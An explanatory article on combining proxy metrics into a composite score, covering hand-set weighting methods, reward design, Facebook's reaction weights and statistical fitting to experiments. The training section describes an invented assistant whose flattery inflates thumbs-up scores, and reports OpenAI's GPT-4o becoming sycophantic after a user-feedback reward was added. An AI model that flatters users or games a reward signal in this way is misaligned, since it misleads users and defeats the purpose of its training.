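# Learned versus hand-set weights for combining proxy metrics

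## What are proxy weights, and how can they be set?

Proxy weights are the numbers that set how much each proxy metric counts in a combined score. Organisations often cannot measure the outcome they want in time to act on it, so they use proxy metrics that they can measure sooner. For example, a subscription service wants customers who will still be paying next year, but it has to choose between two versions of its product this month. It therefore combines clicks, ratings and return visits into one score and uses that score to choose.

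The target outcome is what the designer wants, and technology firms often call it the north star. A proxy metric, or proxy, is a quantity used in place of the target outcome because it is cheaper or faster to measure. An outcome label is one measurement of the target outcome itself, such as the fact that a particular customer renewed. A composite objective is the single score produced by combining several proxies.

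Large online services use proxies because their tests are too short to rely on the north star. According to *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025), engineers usually try a change on a small share of users for a week or two, then decide whether to launch it to everyone. In that time, the north star often moves too little to distinguish from noise, and its early value can mislead because novelty wears off and users adapt. Across more than 300 experiments on a recommendation system, Zito and colleagues compared 70 candidate metrics and found that those that responded more readily to changes tended to track the long-term north star less well. They therefore combined several metrics into one.

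### The weighted sum

The usual way to combine proxies is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is one proxy's value for the item being assessed (a conversation, a video, an experiment), each w is that proxy's weight, and S is the composite. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a leaked TikTok document with a ranking score of this form. The score adds the predicted probability of a like times one weight, the predicted probability of a comment times another, and similar terms for expected viewing time and the chance that the user plays the video.

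If the score is used only for ranking, only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles every score without changing the order. When less of a metric is better, as with users abandoning a page, Zito and colleagues first reverse the metric's sign, so that every weight can be zero or positive and a bigger weight always means more importance.

In an invented example, a firm runs a support assistant and wants its customers' problems to stay solved. To check, it has to phone customers a month later and grade what they say. This is expensive, so only a few hundred conversations get an outcome label. Two proxies are available sooner. Proxy A is an expert check, in which a support engineer scores the assistant's answer out of 100. Proxy B is the user's thumbs-up, recorded as 1 if given and 0 otherwise.

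Among the labelled conversations, A has a correlation of 0.6 with the target outcome, B has a correlation of 0.5 with it, and A and B have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. Correlation runs from −1 to 1. On a straight-line estimate, a conversation one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) above average on A will be 0.6 standard deviations above average on the target outcome. The correlation between A and B is low enough that each proxy provides information the other lacks, so it helps to use both. These made-up figures describe the assistant before anyone has tried to raise its scores.

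### Why a weight means nothing without a scale

Suppose the expert marks have a standard deviation of 5 points and half of all users give a thumbs-up, so B has a standard deviation of 0.5. A manager who thinks the two proxies are equally important gives each a weight of 1 and adds them.

The manager's composite is nearly identical to A, because a metric with ten times the spread has ten times the effect at the same weight. A conversation scores 5 points higher if it is one standard deviation better on A, but only half a point higher if it is one standard deviation better on B. The composite has a correlation of 0.996 with A and 0.63 with the target outcome, only slightly above the 0.6 that A reaches alone.

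The manager can fix this by standardising each metric, which means subtracting its average from each value and dividing the result by its standard deviation. Both proxies then have a standard deviation of 1, so equal weights give them equal influence. The composite's correlation with the target outcome rises to 0.68, which is (0.6 + 0.5) divided by the square root of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.3). Weights of 1 on A and 10 on B would produce the same ranking from the raw numbers, but an outsider who saw those weights would probably conclude that the firm cares ten times as much about thumbs-ups as about correct answers.

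Outsiders do make this mistake. In August 2026 the social network X published the working weights behind its For You feed. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. The headline of a Russian report by Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), translates as "Copying a link is 40 times as valuable as a like". After the company, then called Twitter, published earlier weights in 2023, CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* calculated that a reply was worth 27 retweets if the numbers were taken at face value.

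Proxy weights can't be compared directly, because their sizes depend partly on how rare each action is and what units it is measured in. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through X's 2026 code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take the action. Rare actions have tiny probabilities, so they need large weights to affect the total. The formula doesn't count likes or reports, so the popular claim that one report to the moderators (weight −234) wipes out 468 likes (weight 0.5 each) is false. Units also affect the size of a weight. X puts a weight of 0.004 on each second that a viewer is predicted to spend on a post; if its engineers had counted in minutes, the weight would be 0.24 and the feed would be identical.

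Twitter's engineers first set the weights so that each term would on average contribute a near-equal amount to the score, according to company documentation quoted in the *Engagement Weight Calculator*. In that page's worked example, a like with a predicted probability of 20% adds 0.10 to a post's score, while a reply that the post's author then engages with adds 0.75 at a probability of only 1%. The weights differ by a factor of 150, but the contributions differ by a factor of only 7.5. For ranking, however, the weights should equalise how much each term's contribution varies between posts, not its average. If every post had the same 1% chance of such a reply, the term would add 0.75 to every score and leave the order unchanged.

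Standardising also has a limit, because it uses the average and spread of a particular sample at a particular time. If nearly every user later gives a thumbs-up, B will hardly vary, and a weight chosen for the old spread will have much less effect than intended.

### Judgement or data

Hand-set weights are those that people choose themselves. According to Milli and colleagues, employees choose the weights on most recommender systems, using A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions), user surveys and their own qualitative impressions. Employees also change the weights often. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* that Twitter stored its formula apart from the main code because staff needed to adjust it so frequently.

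Equal weights are a special case of hand-set weights. Someone chooses which proxies to include and which direction counts as good for each, standardises them, and gives them all the same weight. People sometimes do this because they don't know which proxies matter more, but it is still a choice and should be judged by its results against other ways of setting the weights.

The alternative is to fit the weights by estimating them from cases where both the proxies and the target outcome were recorded. The most common method, least squares, picks the weights whose scores come closest to the outcome labels. Zito and colleagues instead search for weights that balance how often the composite detects an effect in an experiment with how closely it follows the long-term north star. They report composites eight times as sensitive as the north star itself. Any such method needs outcome labels, so the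 support firm can fit weights only because it makes those phone calls.

The distinction between learned and hand-set weights is not sharp in practice. Staff who adjust weights after reading A/B results are using data, and an analyst who fits weights has already decided which proxies to include and what to count as the target outcome. Weights are best called learned when a stated procedure computes them from outcome labels, so that someone else with the same labels would get the same numbers, and hand-set when a person chooses them by judgement, even if data informs that judgement.

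### Questions of fact and questions of value

How well a thumbs-up tracks a solved problem is a question of fact. The firm can get a better answer by making more phone calls, and if the answer changes next year, more calls will reveal that.

Suppose the firm also wants short waiting times, and a more careful assistant is slower. The firm must then decide how many extra minutes of waiting it would accept to solve one more problem in a hundred. It can't work this out from outcome labels, even if it calls every customer, because the answer depends on how much the two goals matter relative to each other. A survey of customers' preferences would help, but somebody must still decide how much those preferences count against the firm's costs.

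Milli and colleagues show, in a mathematical model of a recommender system, that the best weights depend on whom they are meant to benefit. Two producers compete for one user's attention and can put effort into inflating clicks or likes. The best weights for the user are higher on behaviours that reveal what the user values and that the platform can predict with little noise. How easily producers can inflate a behaviour makes no difference to the user, because in equilibrium both producers inflate equally and the ranking stays the same. But this inflation wastes the producers' effort, so the best weights for them are higher on behaviours that are hard to manipulate.

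Readers can rarely tell from a published weight whether it reflects a belief about evidence or a value judgement. If the support firm puts twice as much weight on the expert check as on the thumbs-up, it may believe that the check is better evidence of a solved problem, or it may believe that correct answers matter more than pleased customers. The firm can test only the first belief against outcome labels. Fitting the weights moves the value judgement into the definition of the target outcome. If the firm defines success as a problem that stays solved for a month, courtesy gets weight only to the extent that it helps predict that outcome.

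### Predicting, selecting and training

How good the weights need to be depends on what the composite is used for. The least demanding use is prediction. The firm scores last week's conversations to estimate which went badly, then calls those customers first. This doesn't change the conversations themselves. With equal weights and a correlation of 0.68, the estimates will be rough but useful.

A second use is choosing among existing options. For example, the assistant drafts five replies and sends the one with the highest score, or a product team runs twenty experiments and ships the version that scores best. If the relation between score and outcome is linear, a reply two standard deviations above average on the composite will, on average, be about 1.4 standard deviations above average on the target outcome (2 × 0.68). The top-scoring option is therefore usually a good choice, but its outcome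 is usually less far above average than its score. The correlations were also measured across different conversations, some with easy questions and some with hard ones, so the same proxies may be worse at distinguishing between five answers to one question.

Training is a more demanding use of the weights because the developer repeatedly adjusts the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers. This process will turn up any kind of answer that scores well, including kinds that were rare or absent when the firm chose its weights. Suppose flattery raises the share of users who give a thumbs-up from 50% to 90%, an increase of 0.8 standard deviations, but solves no problems. With both proxies standardised and equally weighted, the average composite score rises as much as it would if the expert's marks went up by 0.8 standard deviations, or 4 points. Weights that predicted well on last week's conversations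 can therefore fail badly as a training objective, even if there was no mistake in the original estimates.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT‑4o in April 2025, when an update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs-up signal was only one of those changes, so the episode doesn't show its separate effect. But the result is consistent with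 a weighted sum, where adding a term reduces the share of every existing term even if the old weights stay the same.

### Goodhart effects

A Goodhart effect is the weakening or reversal of the link between a proxy and the target outcome when someone selects on the proxy or optimises it. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, in a line that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The damage varies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the target outcome plus an error, and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution; when extreme errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's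 Law*, distinguish four kinds:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors, such as the answers that happened to reach a lenient marker.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the target outcome no longer holds.
- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not carry through to the target outcome, as when longer answers used to be better only because informative answers run long.
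- Adversarial: another party with its own goals manipulates the proxy, like a contractor on a thumbs-up bonus who begs users for clicks.

The four often occur together, and better weights are a remedy for some of them much more than for others.

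## How do experts choose weights?

Experts set weights by hand in two main ways. They answer structured questions about how much each metric matters, or they run the system and change the weights until they like what it does. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options when their criteria conflict, developed the question-based procedures. Engineers who train AI systems mostly rely on trial and error.

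### Direct rating and swing weighting

In direct rating, the expert gives each metric a number for importance, perhaps from 0 to 10, and an analyst divides each number by the total so that the weights sum to 1. This takes a few minutes. But how important a metric is depends on how much it could change. If every version of a product keeps users waiting between 2.0 and 2.1 minutes, waiting time should hardly affect the choice between them, however much users hate to wait.

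Swing weighting includes each metric's range in the question experts answer. Suppose the support firm from the earlier example must choose among several versions of its assistant. Across those versions, the average expert mark ranges from 70 to 90, the share of users giving a thumbs-up from 45% to 60%, and the average wait from 6 minutes down to 2.

1. The manager imagines a version with the worst value on every metric: a mark of 70, 45% thumbs-up and a 6-minute wait.
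2. She decides which single metric she would most like to move from its worst value to its best. She picks the expert mark, and that swing gets 100 points.
3. She compares the other swings with it. Cutting the wait from 6 minutes to 2 seems 60% as valuable, so it gets 60 points. Raising thumbs-ups from 45% to 60% gets 40.
4. The analyst divides by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5 for the mark, 0.3 for waiting time and 0.2 for thumbs-ups.

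To score a version, the analyst puts each metric on a scale from 0 (worst in the range) to 1 (best). Version P has a mark of 86, 48% thumbs-up and a 5-minute wait, which become 0.8, 0.2 and 0.25. Its composite is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.515. Version Q has a mark of 78, 57% thumbs-up and a 3-minute wait. Its composite is higher, at 0.585, so the firm should ship Q.

The manager can check her weights by working out the trade-offs they imply. Four minutes of waiting are worth 0.3, so one minute is worth 0.075. Twenty marks are worth 0.5, so one mark is worth 0.025. So she is treating one less minute of waiting as equal to three extra marks from the expert. If that looks wrong to her, she should change the points.

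The weights hold only for the ranges the manager had in mind. Suppose someone adds a version with a 10-minute wait, which nobody would ship. The waiting scale now covers eight minutes instead of four. If the analyst leaves the weight at 0.3, each minute counts half as much as before, and P overtakes Q by 0.6275 to 0.6225 although neither version has changed. The analyst therefore has to ask the manager again. If each minute still matters as much to her, the longer swing should get 120 points, which puts Q ahead again.

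### Pairwise comparison and ranking

Some people find it easier to compare two metrics than to rate several at once. In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, a person compares every pair of metrics and says how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale up to 9. Suppose the manager says the expert mark matters twice as much as waiting time and four times as much as thumbs-ups, and waiting time matters three times as much as thumbs-ups. Her answers conflict slightly, because the first and third imply that the expert mark matters six times as much as thumbs-ups, not four.

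To reconcile them, the analyst multiplies each metric's ratios together and takes the cube root. The mark gets the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2. Waiting time gets the cube root of ½ × 1 × 3, about 1.14, and thumbs-ups get the cube root of ¼ × ⅓ × 1, about 0.44. Dividing by the total gives 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. (Saaty's own calculation uses the main eigenvector of the table of ratios, which comes to the same thing with three metrics.)

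Saaty also proposed a consistency ratio, which compares the contradictions in the answers with those in random answers. His rule of thumb is to repeat the questions if the ratio is above 0.1, and here it is under 0.02. A low ratio shows that the manager's answers are consistent with each other, but they could still be wrong about every metric. The method also becomes tedious with many metrics, since ten metrics need 45 comparisons. And "importance" is as vague here as in direct rating unless the analyst asks about swings.

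Rank-order formulas ask for even less. The psychologist Ward Edwards and his co-author F. Hutton Barron proposed in 1994 that the expert should only put the swings in order, and let a formula turn the order into weights. With k metrics, the one ranked in place i gets

wᵢ = (1/k) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/k)

Rank-order centroid weights are the average of all the sets of weights that fit a ranking of the metrics by importance. For three metrics, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. They are a reasonable guess when the analyst knows only the ranking.

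The guess can still change the decision. The manager's points rank the mark first, waiting time second and thumbs-ups third. If the analyst had kept only that order, P would have won by 0.58 to 0.54 with centroid weights, but Q would have won by 0.58 to 0.52 with a simpler formula that sets the weights in the ratio 3:2:1. Both formulas are consistent with her ranking, so she would have to say more about how far apart the metrics are in importance to settle the choice between P and Q.

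### Trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function that scores what a system does, and trains the system to get a high total score. For a self-driving car, the function might be a weighted sum of progress along the road, passenger comfort and distance from other cars. The developer guesses some weights, trains the system, watches it drive, then changes the weights and trains again.

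In reinforcement learning, experts usually choose reward weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports correspondence with eight research teams about how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a linear reward function and then adjusted its weights or attributes by hand until the system learned something satisfactory. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function.

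Booth and colleagues also watched 30 participants from four American research universities choose reward values. Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be fed for as many of 200 time steps as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and the reward values for four states: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither.

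Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function that was wrong for the task, meaning that an agent maximising it would not stay fed as well as it could. Most of the mistakes showed up only in harder layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions worked, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

The most common cause was that people scored how good each state was and forgot that the agent adds up the scores. One participant gave 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both, which is a sensible-looking ranking of the states. With these rewards, the agent's best strategy is to stay by the water and drink forever, because it collects 0.3 at every step there, while walking to the food risks a spell of thirst and negative rewards. In the study, 83% of participants reasoned about rewards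 state by state, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

Trial and error can also produce weights that suit only one training set-up. In Booth and colleagues' study, 22 participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had dropped a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, they ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the agents trained on them ate. They then lowered the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8. The new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order.

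These figures come from one toy problem, and the participants were not all experienced designers. Seven were undergraduates, 22 were master's or doctoral students, and one was a postdoctoral researcher; passing a thorough course on the subject was enough to qualify. No one fitted weights to data for comparison, so the study is not evidence that fitting would have done better. The participants did have an easier job than most designers, though, because they could measure the target outcome exactly. Every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step the agent was fed and 0 otherwise, yet all but one participant added other rewards.

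A designer can catch some of these errors by comparing what the reward function rewards with what people say they want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how closely the two match on sets of recorded runs, and warns that the score will be misleading if people's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.

### What the expert has to know

Whichever procedure an expert uses, the quality of her weights is limited by her knowledge of the metrics. She needs to know whether more of each metric is good or bad, which can differ between groups of users. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), quotes an internal Facebook note from December 2019, according to which people in Myanmar took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult. A single positive weight on "haha" was therefore wrong for at least some posts there.

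She also needs to know how strongly each metric tracks the target outcome, though a rough idea may be enough, since equal weights often predict nearly as well as fitted ones when the directions are right. Knowing the range over which each metric will vary is harder, because the range can change after she has set the weights. In the opposite-corner layouts, for example, a reward that worked when the walk was short failed when it was long. This is also why Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she had considered.

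Finally, the expert has to know who could game each metric, and how easily. For example, a contractor whose bonus depends on thumbs-up ratings could raise the count by begging users for them.

### Why organisations still set weights by hand

Hand-set weights can be used from the first day. If a firm launches a new product and the target outcome is whether customers stay for two years, it will have no outcome labels for two years, but it still has to rank things in the meantime.

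Trade-offs between goals, such as the manager's exchange of three marks for one minute, also require judgement. She can state that value openly and defend it to colleagues, who might not notice it if it were built into the definition of a target outcome.

A person can also adjust weights for gaming that has not happened yet. If no contractor has begged for clicks so far, the weight on thumbs-ups fitted to last year's labels will be too high once there is a bonus. The manager can lower that weight on the day she announces the bonus. Milli and colleagues suggest that humans may be better than automated methods at accounting for such strategic behaviour. They mention YouTube, which moved its emphasis from views towards likes and dislikes to discourage clickbait titles.

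Milli and colleagues also say simple weights are popular because designers can interpret them. Outsiders can interpret them too if they are published. Twitter released exact weights for ten behaviours in 2023. In X's list of August 2026, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report has a weight of −234. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, so a 0.22% chance that the viewer will report a post is enough to cancel the gain from a like that is certain. Raising the chance that the viewer copies the link by one percentage point adds 0.2 to the score, as much as raising the chance of a like by 40 points. Anyone who disagrees with these trade-offs can now dispute specific numbers with X, though they can't tell from the numbers why X chose them.

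Many designers never publish their weights. Of the ten papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examines closely, only one fully described its reward function and the related training settings; the other nine teams supplied the details by correspondence. Facebook's weights became public when Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. One note indexed in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, is titled "Should We Reduce the MSI Weight of Sticker Comments?", which suggests that staff discussed the weights in detail.

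### Facebook's reaction weights

In January 2018, Facebook began ranking its News Feed by a points total called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Staff had little more than a month to decide the points. According to Metz, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to estimate how much more people post when they receive them. They then set the weights by hand, giving 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a substantial comment. Interactions between strangers earned 0.3 times the usual points.

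The data measured different target outcomes. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said publicly that the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in the internal documents. Users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and the company feared they would eventually leave. The change helped with this, as comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

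Publishers and politicians had meanwhile learned which posts the ranking rewarded. In autumn 2018, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while his other material struggled. By April 2019, a political party in Poland had told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had led it to raise its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. These complaints were mostly about comments and reshares, so they don't show how much harm the weight on emoji reactions did alone.

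In late 2017, before the launch, an employee asked on an internal message board whether giving reactions five times the weight of a like would fill the feed with controversial posts, since stories that enrage people collect angry reactions. Colleagues replied that this was possible and that the company was working on the problem. All the reactions, including the angry one, started at 5 points.

In April 2019 another employee wrote that he had been collecting evidence of political figures exploiting the angry reaction, though he and his colleagues agreed there wasn't much yet. A company study that November found that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions seemed more frequent on civic and health misinformation, and on toxic political posts, than on other civic and health content. By December, an angry reaction counted as much as 4 likes. A researcher pointed out that Zuckerberg had told users to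 click the angry face if they disliked something, so people who followed his advice were signaling to the algorithm that they wanted more of what they disliked.

In January 2020 Facebook decided to cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 points, keeping them equal. One researcher explained that the company was wary of "imposing judgement on different emotions' values". Equal weights were also a judgement, and the company already had evidence against it. In July 2020 an internal report also found that the more "haha" reactions a civic post had, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community. In September Facebook approved separate weights: 2 for "love" and "care", 1 for "haha", "wow" and the sad face, and 0 for angry. It planned to introduce them around 1 October.

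The angry reaction therefore kept a positive weight for nearly 33 months after launch. Its weight reached zero about a year and a half after the first recorded suspicion that politicians were exploiting the reaction, and ten or eleven months after a study linked it to misinformation. Facebook delayed partly to wait for better evidence, but it was also reluctant to lower MSI. When staff proposed removing a separate boost for posts likely to be reshared down long chains, Zuckerberg was willing to test the change but, according to an April 2020 memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was now judging fixes to MSI, its proxy for well-being, by whether they lowered MSI.

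Even the final cut depended on more than evidence. Staff considered leaving the angry reaction at 0.5 points and, according to the proposal that Metz quotes, consulted the communications department about which number would be more "externally defendable".

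## How are weights fitted to data?

Computing the weights is routine once an analyst has cases with outcome labels. The choice of cases matters more, because the same proxy can get a large positive weight when the cases are individual users and a negative one when the cases are past experiments.

### Least squares

Least squares picks the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the composite and the outcome labels. In the support firm's example, the expert check (A) and thumbs-ups (B) have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the target outcome, and 0.3 with each other. Call their weights a and b, with everything standardised. At the best weights, the remaining errors have no correlation with either proxy, since otherwise a small change in a weight would shrink them. That condition gives one equation per proxy:

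0.6 = a + 0.3b

0.5 = 0.3a + b

The first equation splits A's correlation with the outcome into A's own weight and a part that arises because B tends to be high when A is high. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.45/0.91, or about 0.49, and b = 0.32/0.91, or about 0.35.

With any number of proxies, the same condition gives

w = Σ⁻¹c

Here c lists each proxy's covariance with the outcome, and Σ is the table of covariances between the proxies. Covariance is correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so it equals correlation for standardised metrics. Multiplying c by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of Σ, solves all the equations at once. The method also works on raw numbers. Since A has a standard deviation of 5 points and B of 0.5, the raw weights are 0.099 per point on the expert mark and 0.70 per thumbs-up.

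The fitted composite correlates at 0.687 with the target outcome, and the equally weighted composite correlates at 0.682. The firm therefore gains almost nothing by fitting, even before allowing for sampling error in weights estimated from a few hundred phone calls.

If A and B were uncorrelated with each other, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.5. The overlap lowers both weights because the two proxies partly carry the same information, which the composite should count only once. As the overlap grows, most of the weight goes to the stronger proxy. At a correlation of 0.8 between A and B, the weights are 0.56 and 0.06, and at 0.9 they are 0.79 and −0.21. Thumbs-ups are still positively correlated with solved problems, but B's weight is negative because, among conversations with the same expert mark, those with a thumbs-up turn out slightly worse.

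So a fitted weight measures what a proxy adds to the others in the composite, not how well it tracks the outcome on its own. If the firm adds a second satisfaction rating that largely repeats the thumbs-up, the weight on thumbs-ups will fall even though they are as informative as before.

### Users or experiments?

The firm's labels compare one conversation with another, but the firm may want to use the composite to choose between versions of its assistant. Customers with easy problems tend to give a thumbs-up, and easy problems tend to stay solved, so the two are positively correlated across conversations even if no change that raises thumbs-ups has ever led to more problems being solved. Subscription services have the same difficulty with heavy users, who click more and cancel less. A redesign that gets everyone to click more won't necessarily make light users less likely to cancel.

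*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) uses clickbait to show a problem with fitting weights to differences between users. Users who click more may also buy more, but changes that make a page more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases. Weights fitted to users would reward those changes. An analyst can avoid this problem by fitting the weights to past randomised experiments. Each experiment has a treatment effect on each metric, which is the difference in the metric's average between users who received the change and users who didn't. The analyst treats each experiment as one data point and uses least squares to predict the effect on the north star from the effects on the proxies.

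Using experiments doesn't fully remove the influence of heavy users, though. Each experiment measures its effects on clicks and on retention with the same people. If chance puts a few more heavy users in the treatment group, both metrics look better there, even if the change did nothing. The covariance that an analyst observes is therefore

observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

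Running larger experiments shrinks the second term, but running more experiments of the same size doesn't. At Netflix, Bibaut and colleagues used 96 comparisons to estimate the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric. When they cut each experiment down to one million users, the slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. They correct for this by estimating the covariance of the errors from user data, where it is easy to measure precisely, and subtracting it. This cut the median bias by about 63%, though they measured bias against their own corrected estimate from the full-sized experiments, since nobody knows the true covariance.

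Even perfectly estimated weights predict a new change's whole effect on retention only under the causal assumption that the change affects retention only through the proxies. For example, a composite of click metrics would miss the effect of a price rise that drives customers away without altering their clicks.

Recent evidence suggests that the correction can also do harm when a team uses it to pick a proxy from a list. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the online retailer Zalando. The north star was profit up to four weeks after the experiment, and only about 10% of the variation in its measured effects was real. In simulations matched to these data, uncorrected correlations ranked a random pair of candidates correctly 82% of the time. The most aggressive correction did so 64% of the time, even with the exact error covariance.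 A mild correction, which adjusted only for noise in the proxy, did best at 85%.

Provenzano explains this with two invented candidates. The better one has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star and an error covariance of 1.0, and the worse one has 0.8 and 0.4. Their measured covariances are 2.0 and 1.2 before correction, and 1.0 and 0.8 after it. The order is right both times, but correction shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing the uncertainty from having few experiments. The team would therefore need sixteen times as many experiments to be equally sure of the order.

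Which side is right depends on whether the relationship between two metrics across users is a good guide to how changes affect them. At Zalando it was, as the two relationships had a rank correlation of 0.65 across candidate metrics. With clickbait, the relationship across users would point the wrong way, so subtracting the shared error should help. Zalando's result also comes from ranking single candidates, many of them ready-made composites. Fitting weights requires the sizes of the covariances as well as their order, so the case for correcting them is stronger there.

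### Sensitivity against alignment

An experiment's results contain noise too, and that affects which weights are best. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome. For a single proxy this is

quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

where r is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the outcome, noise is the variance of the proxy's measurement error in the experiment, and signal is the variance of its true effects across experiments.

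Suppose repeat visits have r = 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8, while clicks have r = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.56. The quality of repeat visits is 0.9/√(1 + 8) = 0.30 and that of clicks is 0.5/√(1 + 0.56) = 0.40, so clicks are the better proxy in a small experiment. With ten times as many users, both ratios fall to a tenth and the qualities become 0.67 and 0.49, which makes repeat visits the better proxy.

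For a composite, Tripuraneni and colleagues choose weights of zero or more that maximise this quality, and they point out that an investor faces the same problem. Each proxy is like an asset whose expected return is its covariance with the long-term outcome and whose risk is the standard deviation of its measured effects, including noise. The best weights maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is return divided by risk. The method doesn't give high weights to two proxies that largely duplicate each other, just as an investor doesn't put a lot of money into two shares that rise and fall together.

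They tested this on 307 experiments from a Google recommendation system, using three proxies that experts had picked. They fitted the weights on three quarters of the experiments and checked them on the rest. Their main score is the number of experiments in which the composite and the long-term metric both moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved significantly in opposite directions, scaled to a maximum of 1. The composite scored 0.67. The best single proxy scored 0.61, as did a composite with fixed weights chosen to maximise this score. The gain over fixed weights is modest, and the long-term metric used for checking was itself noisy. One of the experts' proxies seemed intuitively reasonable but scored only 0.10, and a mixture of the other two made it redundant.

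That fixed-weight baseline came from an early version of Zito and colleagues' method. They keep sensitivity and alignment separate instead of merging them into one number. They divide the range of sensitivity into 14 bands and, within each band, search for the weights whose composite correlates best with the long-term north star. Their long-term north star is the number of daily active users in the last week of a 30-day experiment. The result is a Pareto front, a set of composites none of which can become more sensitive without losing correlation. The more sensitive composites on the front put less weight on the short-term north star and more on metrics of specific user actions.

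The team then uses judgement to pick one composite from the front, partly on product grounds. Zito and colleagues fitted their weights on about 300 experiments and tested the composite on more than 500 later ones. When the long-term north star moved significantly, the composite also did in 72% of cases, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. The composite never moved significantly in the opposite direction in this test, and did so in under 1% of experiments in their other analyses.

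Both methods rely on future experiments resembling past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues warn that their method may do badly where the relationships between metrics are changing quickly. If clicks stopped correlating with retention last month, a weight fitted to several years of experiments would hardly change.

### Blending a proxy with the outcome itself

Sometimes a team can measure the north star in the experiment, only very noisily. It could then use the proxy, the north star or both. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out the best mixture for a team that ships a change whenever the blended effect is significantly above zero. For reasonably large experiments, the best weights are approximately proportional to

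(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ is the covariance table of true effects on the proxy and the north star, and Γ is the column of Σ that gives each metric's covariance with the north star. Ω is the covariance table of the two metrics across individual users, n is the number of users in each arm (treatment or control), and z is the number of standard errors above zero that the team requires before it ships. Without the middle term, the formula is least squares again and puts all the weight on the north star, because the north star's true effect is its own best predictor. The middle term penalises noisy metrics and shrinks as n grows.

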